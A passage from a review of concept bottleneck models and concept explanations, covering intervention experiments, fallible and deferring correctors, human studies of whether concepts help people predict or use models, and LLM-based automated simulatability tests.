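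Correcting a concept that the model already has right still changes its score. In a label-free model, a correction sets the score to a standard low value for "no" or a standard high value for "yes" (the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores). If those values are −2 and 2, a round head that scored 0.4 now scores 2. The answer to "is the head round?" is still yes, but the label predictor loses any information that was in the original score.

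The table shows the average change in accuracy for the robots that the program corrected.

| Concept set | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The 7 concepts in the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| 12 concepts that annotators would list | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| The same 12, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| 12 concepts written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| 12 words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

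Most or all of the damage therefore comes from overwriting the scores, whatever the new values are. The researchers conclude that these models depend on leakage, which any correction destroys. That is probably the main reason, but the test can't rule out that the label predictor also does badly because scores that are all at the extremes are an unusual input. The Matryoshka result suggests that this can happen.

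On real images too, correcting concepts improved models trained on human labels but not label-free models. On Derm7pt, correcting every concept raised a model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% with up to two corrections, and ended at 68.8% with all concepts corrected. On 25 CUB species with a separate set of labels for each photograph, the model with human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while the label-free model fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single training run, but the difference between the two models' changes is large.

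These checks are important because the robots' percentages are a poor guide to any real task. Researchers can change one thing at a time in a synthetic task, so they can establish that a mechanism exists and what causes it, but not how common it is elsewhere. Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to apply to a real task only if that task has the same structure, and they warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

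Models with machine-made labels can still benefit from corrections that adjust concept scores instead of overwriting them. Shi and colleagues added a fixed amount to the score of every concept that was present. This mostly preserved the differences between the original scores, and accuracy on their benchmark improved.

### Correctors who make mistakes

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested two fallible correctors in place of the perfect program. One was a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. The other was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a sharper picture of the robot and was right about 80% of the time overall. With the right concept set and one correction per robot, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while the language model lowered it to 83.9%.

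The difference between the expert and the language model came from their answers about knees. The language model was right about knees only 50% of the time, no better than the detector it was supposed to correct, and made up for this on concepts that seldom needed correcting. Exchanging only the answers about knees swapped their results almost exactly, to 84.0% for the expert and 88.5% for the language model. Exchanging the answers about any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A stronger model might recognize knees, but average accuracy across concepts would still be the wrong way to judge a corrector.

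The expert also did more harm when making more corrections, with accuracy falling from 88.6% after one correction to 86.0% after all of them. An expert who is right 80% of the time improves on a detector that guesses, but if the detector is right 97% of the time, letting the expert overrule it adds 17 errors per hundred robots. Park and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong values and found that a few did little damage to a model trained on clean labels but noticeably more to models trained on noisy labels.

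A model can learn when to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train each concept detector to choose between answering and handing the question to a person. A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and asking costs an extra λ. Asking therefore pays when

λ + (person's error rate) < (detector's error rate).

Asking is worthwhile for the robots' knees, with error rates of 20% and 50%, when λ is below 0.3, but never for the detector that is right 97% of the time.

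For one CUB photograph of a sparrow partly hidden by grass, the model selected only five of the 112 concepts to ask about, including the covered underparts, and the answers were enough to correct its prediction of the species. Over the whole dataset, however, Pugnana and colleagues found no advantage in asking about concepts when the simulated people were as unsure as CUB's annotators.

Letting the model also ask for the final answer helped most when the concept list was incomplete, because asking about another concept on the list couldn't supply the missing information. On CIFAR-10, where the concepts couldn't separate deer from cats, accuracy was 90.7% when the model could ask only about concepts. It rose to 98.4% when the model could also ask for the answer, and the model still classified 82% of the images itself.

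These people were simulated or had labelled the images beforehand. Real users at least tend to change the right values, as Bogani and colleagues found with the two sparrows.

### A sensible constraint that blocked corrections

Developers sometimes restrict the label predictor's weights to match expert knowledge, for example by requiring that a symptom never lowers the predicted risk of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a restriction on the robots. Knees occur in both types and the detector can't identify them, so a developer might reasonably rule out a negative weight for knees. The true weight is negative, so training with this constraint set it to zero.

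An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the mistake. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before any corrections the constrained model did better on new robots because it ignored the knee score, which was pure noise. But that score was also the one users most needed to correct, and correcting it did nothing because its weight was zero. Fixing every concept gained the constrained model only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained one.

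Sequential training can have a similar effect, since the label predictor learns to give little weight to concepts that the detector can't recognise. This may be why Shin and colleagues found corrections most effective when the label predictor was trained on the true concepts instead. Such a model may be less accurate before correction, so a developer who expects users to make corrections should compare models both before and after.

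### Checking Sudoku grids

Corrections can also reduce people's work. In the second task from Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks completed, partly handwritten Sudoku grids against the 27 row, column and block concepts described earlier.

The model answers only when it is confident, an arrangement that the researchers take from *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024). If the probability that a grid is valid falls between a threshold τ and 1 − τ, the model passes the grid to a person. Developers set τ so that the answers it does give reach a required accuracy, here 99%. The person can then verify a few concepts, which may make the model confident enough to answer. The measure of success is

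work saved = share of grids the model answers − average share of concepts a person checks.

The standard bottleneck answered 84.0% of the grids when people could check up to three concepts per uncertain grid. People checked 2.1% of all the concepts, and subtracting this from 84.0% gives the work saved, 81.9%. The table gives the work saved for clear images (50 pixels per cell) and blurred ones (10 pixels).

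| Model | Clear: no checks | Up to three | All | Blurred: no checks | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.6% | – | – | 4.3% | – | – |
| Standard bottleneck | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 53.4% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 26.5% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 43.4% |

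The ordinary network was almost never confident enough to answer. The comparison somewhat favors the concept models, because the developers built the puzzle's structure into the standard bottleneck's detector, which pools the digits by row, column and block. The ordinary network had to learn that structure from 600 training grids. The results also varied a lot between training runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

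Blurring the images did so much harm because one wrong concept can spoil a grid. The errors came in clusters, since one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block together, so fewer grids had an error than the earlier calculation predicted by assuming independent errors. On the clear images, 2.5% of the concepts were wrong and a quarter of the grids had an error, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. On the blurred images, 7.7% of the concepts were wrong and 59% of the grids had an error, compared with 89% under independence.

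Checking more concepts didn't always save more work. With every concept verified, the standard bottleneck answered more of the clear grids (88.5%), but the checks took more work than the extra answers saved. About 42% of the grids it had passed to a person stayed uncertain even then, because the label predictor had never fully learned that a single violation makes a grid invalid. Given the true concepts of a grid with two violations, the fewest an invalid grid can have, it still assigned a probability of 0.89 to the grid being valid.

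Because the rules of Sudoku are known, a developer can avoid this by writing the rule into the model. In a separate test, the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels. A learned label predictor lost about five points of accuracy and the ordinary network lost about twenty, while the model with the written rule lost no accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues expect the Sudoku results to carry over to checking forms and applications, where a document is valid only if every required section is complete.

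## Do concept explanations help people understand or use a model?

In most experiments on correcting a model's concept values, a program supplied the right values from a list of labels. A person has to find the concept in the picture first, and may misread it or not bother to look. Studies with people have measured four different outcomes: whether people like an explanation, get better at predicting what the model will do, discover its faults, or make better decisions with its help. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

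### Can people recognise the concepts?

An explanation that mentions a chandelier doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed the chandelier in the image. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people from Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person looked at ten photographs. Three groups marked whether each concept on a list of 8, 16 or 32 was present in the photograph. A fourth group saw example images of each class instead.

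| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Model's answer predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those in the picture. The first row counts only these misses, not any concepts people ticked that weren't there.

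Studies of discovered concepts usually test whether people can see what a concept's examples have in common. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates. Their own method, also called ConEx, takes a language model's list of features for each class, finds those features in the images with a segmentation model, and builds a concept activation vector from the matching regions. People chose correctly 72.1% of the time with concepts from ConEx, 58.5% with those from ACE and 34.3% with those from MCD, compared with 20% for guessing.

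MCD scored low even though it was among the more faithful methods in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison. Its concepts apparently capture much of what the network computes but are not easy to tell apart. Whether people found concepts recognisable was also a poor guide to how well they matched them, since they found more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's (62.3% against 49.5%) but matched them less well.

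For text, Sun and colleagues showed 42 people four highlighted passages and asked which one didn't belong to the same concept as the others. With their method, people found the odd one out 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset. The best of the older methods scored 63% to 85%, and guessing would give 25%. Tests like this one and the FaCT study's ratings of discovered concepts measure whether a concept makes sense to people, not whether it helps them understand the model.

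### What do people prefer?

In the second part of their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to choose between short explanations and more accurate ones. Bar charts showed participants what share of the model's predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would reproduce. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the experiment doesn't establish a limit on what people can handle. No participant worked with more than 32 concepts, and people predicted the model's output about equally well with 8 and with 32. The longer list mainly slowed them down, to nearly three times as long per photograph. The researchers add that a developer who is debugging a model may accept a longer explanation than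 these participants did. Later studies have still mostly kept the list short. Bogani and colleagues, for example, used six concepts to avoid overloading people.

Ratings can be nearly useless for measuring whether an explanation works. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played blackjack with advice from a model, then rated its explanations on a standard questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 1, players who saw concepts gave average ratings between 0.74 and 0.78, while players who had the same accurate model but no explanation gave 0.74. Each player saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with.

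### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Measuring it is a stricter test than asking people to rate the explanations, because someone who has misunderstood the model will make wrong predictions even if they liked the explanation.

The last row of the table above is an indirect measure of this kind. Participants saw explanations for four scene classes, and the score of each class changed as they ticked concepts. The researchers took the class with the highest score as the participant's prediction. They used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would give the model's predicted class the highest score, so someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The gap between 100% and 64.8% is therefore entirely due to errors in recognising concepts.

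People who saw example images predicted correctly 60.0% of the time and were faster. The difference of about five points is small compared with the variation between people, whose scores had a standard deviation of 24 points with eight concepts and 30 with examples. If the four groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the study doesn't show which kind of explanation was better.

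Sun and colleagues report a much clearer gain. Twenty-four people judged 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Explanation | Beer reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 98.3% | 86.7% |

But people could see the explanation of the same text when they made these predictions, including how much each concept had contributed to each class. Anyone who reads that "tastes watery" counted heavily towards "negative" can guess the answer without learning anything about how the model treats other reviews. The lead over Cockatiel is also only one answer on beer and two on news. Three people judged each text, giving 60 answers per method and dataset.

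On the news articles, ConceptSHAP's explanations raised accuracy by more than seven points, but people's average confidence dropped from 4.44 to 3.80 out of 5.

Geng and colleagues used a harder test with 465 people. Participants studied images and the model's predictions, and all but one group also saw some kind of explanation. They then predicted the model's output on new images without seeing explanations, and repeated this over three sessions. The tasks covered three pairs of animals. The model had a bias in telling huskies from wolves, used a cue that most people wouldn't think of to tell otters from beavers, and made mistakes in telling kit foxes from red foxes. The table shows average accuracy over the three sessions.

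| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Heatmaps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues' own method, marks the image regions that an internal feature depends on. It did significantly better than every alternative, including no explanation, in the task with huskies and wolves. In the otter task, it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but the researchers report no significant advantage over giving no explanation, perhaps because people were already right 89% of the time without one. None of the explanations helped in the fox task, and Geng and colleagues note that the 2023 study that introduced CRAFT had the same result there.

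Unlike VisionLogic, the older methods scored poorly. In the husky task, people who studied CRAFT's explanations predicted the model's behavior less accurately than people who had seen only its answers. An explanation can distract people from a pattern they would have spotted in the examples.

### Finding a model's faults

The husky task is also the best evidence here that concept explanations can reveal a bias. By the third session, people with VisionLogic's explanations correctly predicted 91% of the biased model's answers, compared with 70% for people without explanations.

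Finding a fault in practice is harder, because nobody tells the user that the model has one or which two classes to compare. A 2022 paper led by Julius Adebayo is titled "Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation". For example, a concept-based explanation can reveal that a melanoma classifier relies on rulers only if someone included "ruler" in the concept list.

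The older studies that Furby and colleagues review gave mixed results. When researchers compared how well several kinds of explanation helped people discover biases and predict a model's answers, concept explanations did worse than others. People did better when they could act on the concepts directly. In another study, participants chose which concepts to remove from a model after the correlations between concepts had changed from those it was trained on. Their choices improved the model more than random removal did, and almost as much as retraining.

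### Making decisions with a concept model

Furby and colleagues' blackjack study had 104 players in eight groups. Each player played one game alone and 14 with advice on whether to take another card, stop or give up the hand. Half the groups got advice from a model that was 98.9% accurate in testing, and the other half from one that was 81.3% accurate because it had learned from cards with different artwork for the aces and sevens. The concepts were facts such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some players could also change the concept values with sliders and see how the advice changed. The table shows how often players made the move that a strategy guide recommends.

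| Player's support | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders available but never used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Players without any model got 74.4% right. Seeing concepts improved accuracy over advice alone (p = 0.042, one-sided). A one-sided test assumes in advance that concepts can't do harm, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. Using the sliders made no significant difference to accuracy.

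Players agreed with the model more often when they used the sliders (86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1%). Furby and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, and warn that the trust was sometimes misplaced because accuracy didn't rise with it. But they count a player as agreeing if the chosen move matches the model's advice from either before or after the sliders were moved. So a player who adjusts the concepts until the model recommends the move they already wanted counts as trusting it. Players who used the sliders agreed with the original advice 76.7% of the time, almost the same as players who left the sliders alone.

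With the accurate model, the bigger problem was too little trust. Someone who followed all its advice would have been right about 99% of the time, but no group got much above 90%. Many players probably kept to their own way of playing.

The other study by Furby and colleagues is one of the few to test a concept bottleneck model with clinicians. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether the growths in ten photographs were melanomas or harmless seborrhoeic keratoses. The model classified 70% of these photographs correctly, and the doctors 78.3%. All the doctors saw the concepts and could change them, so the study can't show what the concepts contributed. Those who also saw heatmaps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for the rest, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance.

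Seven of the doctors used the sliders to change concept values, 93 times in all, and only 14 of these changes altered the model's diagnosis. Most of the changes left the concepts as accurate as before or more accurate, but they did not improve the diagnoses. On the photographs where doctors used the sliders, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% for doctors who never used them. Furby and colleagues suggest that the sliders helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy, but doctors may equally have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

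Larger trials with clinicians have used other kinds of explanation. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with ones based on typical examples. Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. In an earlier study by Gaube's group, clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice relied on it anyway, so questionnaire answers may not reflect how people use a model. It is reasonable to expect similar patterns with concept explanations, but this would need testing.

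In the largest decision study, by Bogani and colleagues, concepts seem to have helped people reject a model's bad advice without making them doubt its good advice. Each person saw ten emails, two of which the model got wrong. On those two, people who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.047). The overall scores were closer, at 81% without concepts and 83% with them, which implies that both groups got about 87% of the remaining emails right.

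The researchers think concepts help when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and actively change them. The sparrow task met these conditions better than the email task, since whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers also found signs that people trusted the model less after seeing it get concepts wrong.

### Why the results differ

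| Study | People | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | 125 | Tick concepts that determine a predicted class | Example images | 64.8% against 60.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 24 | Predict the model with the explanation in view | No explanation | Up 18 points (beer) and 16 (news) |
| Geng and colleagues | 465 | Predict the model on new images | No explanation | Up 17 and 9 points, down 2 |
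| Elisha and colleagues | 58 | Match a highlighted concept | ACE | 72.1% against 58.5% |
| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | 104 | Choose a move | Advice only | Up 6 points (accurate model) and 3 (inaccurate) |
| Furby and colleagues, skin | 12 | Diagnose | None without concepts | 78.3% |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 | Sort emails | Model's answer only | 83% against 81% |
| Bogani and colleagues, sparrows | 342 | Name the species | Model's answer only | 83% against 79% with editable concepts |

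Differences in what people had to do explain much of the disagreement. The largest gains came when people had to predict the model's output, and either the explanation more or less revealed the answer or the model followed an odd rule. Gains were smaller when people had to make decisions. This makes sense because even someone who understands a model perfectly needs some independent knowledge of the subject, such as birds or emails, to know when the model is wrong.

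The comparison group also matters. The benefit in the email study came mostly from the model's answer, but without a group that saw only that answer, it would have seemed to come from the concepts.

Sun, Geng, Elisha and their colleagues also tested methods they had invented, while the other three teams tested whether a general type of explanation works. The gains may still be real, and Geng and colleagues' study is strong, but it would be good for another team to repeat it. The blackjack groups had only about 13 players each, too few to reliably detect an improvement of a few points.

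### Language models in place of people

Comparing many explanation methods on many models would take thousands of participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the people with a language model, called the simulator. Its largest experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt, and cost about $7.

The classifiers sort texts, for example by guessing someone's profession from a short biography. A test works like this:

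1. The researchers extract concepts from the classifier's second-to-last layer and describe each one by the five words that activate it most.
2. They measure a concept's importance for a prediction by multiplying its amount by the effect of a small increase on the class score. If a text contains 2 units of a concept and each extra unit raises the "surgeon" score by 1.5, the importance is 3. Concepts with low importance are left out.
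3. In the initial phase, the prompt describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most for each class.
4. In the learning phase, the prompt may show example texts with the classifier's predictions, and sometimes the concepts behind each prediction.
5. In the evaluation phase, the simulator predicts the classifier's output for new texts. It gets no explanations of these texts, because they would give the answer away. Its score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly.

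Two kinds of prompt contain no explanations. One has only the task description, and the other adds the example texts and predictions. Comparing a prompt with explanations to the matching prompt without them shows how much the explanations add.

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, since film reviews are easier to sort than emotions in tweets. Poché and colleagues therefore borrow a voting rule and treat every setting as one vote. For two methods A and B, A gets 2 points for each setting where its score is higher and 1 for each tie:

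P(A, B) = 100 × (2 × wins + ties) / (2 × settings).

If method A beats method B in six of ten settings, ties in one and loses in three, P is 65, so A counts as beating B. The method that beats the most others ranks first. The rule ignores margins, so six narrow wins outweigh three large losses. However, the researchers also compared average scores and found most of the differences significant.

The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, did best with concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation, the method behind ICE and CRAFT. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, an older way of splitting data into directions, tied for second, followed by single neurons used as concepts. The simulator did worse with no explanation, and worst with concepts from principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, two other standard decompositions. The order was similar with Gemini 1.5 Flash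 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as simulators. Non-negative factorisation had an advantage because it was run only on classifiers the researchers had specially trained to avoid negative activations.

Explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt included the real class names. GPT-4o-mini could identify a surgeon from a biography, and seemed to ignore the concepts. The researchers therefore also tested anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". GPT-4o-mini then had to infer what each label meant, and explanations clearly helped.

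### How simulators bypass the explanations

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues cast doubt on both versions of the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up with the same first author. They repeated the experiments with new classifiers and four other simulators, and got broadly the same ranking of methods. They also added heatmap-like word scores and written justifications to see whether the problem was specific to concepts.

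With real class names, a simulator given only the task and those names, without any examples, predictions or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. The test texts were chosen so that the classifier classified half of them correctly, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, the simulator also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably some texts mislead both models in the same way. A score of 70% can therefore suggest a good understanding of the classifier even when the simulator had no information about it.

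Adding explanations of any kind changed few of the simulators' predictions. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators and lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the concepts also made little difference. For the class "dentist", a sparse autoencoder produced words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while singular value decomposition produced "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Yet both methods scored 71.2% on the set of biographies with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

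The simulators may still have made some use of the explanations. Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulator couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

Anonymous labels were meant to solve this problem, but they let a method rank well by revealing what the labels stand for, without describing how the classifier works. The researchers demonstrated this with a deliberately worthless explanation in which each class has a single concept, its own name, so the prediction "surgeon" is explained by the concept "surgeon". When the labels are anonymous, this explanation reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the simulator can then classify the texts from general knowledge. It got the highest scores in the anonymous tests. Hiding the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words like "scalpel" and "operating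 theatre" also reveal the class.

People in human studies, like simulators, can predict a model's answers by solving the task themselves or by reading the answer off the explanation. People in the otter task predicted 89% of the model's answers with no explanation, probably in large part because they could recognise an otter. The beer drinkers saw explanations that listed each concept's contribution to each class, which came close to stating the model's answer. A person's score, like a simulator's, means little without a comparison that shows how well someone can do in these two ways alone.

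The follow-up recommends including more of the classifier's mistakes in the test, choosing tasks that the simulator can't easily solve alone, and using several simulators and enough repeated runs. It also recommends including the worthless class-name explanation, since a method that can't beat it in an anonymous test hasn't shown that it conveys more than the labels.

The simulators in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning step by step, so today's strongest models might make better use of an explanation. They would also classify the texts better, which may not help. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever the prompt contained. If the classifier misclassifies half the texts in a test, simulators that do this score near 50% however good the explanation is.

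Automated tests are still useful for narrowing down a long list of methods before a study with people. The same methods came last in both papers, and they did worse than no explanation, so it would be hard to justify paying participants to test them. The rankings are a much weaker guide to the methods near the top. Poché and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no proof people would rank the methods in the same order, and the follow-up didn't test its rankings on people either.
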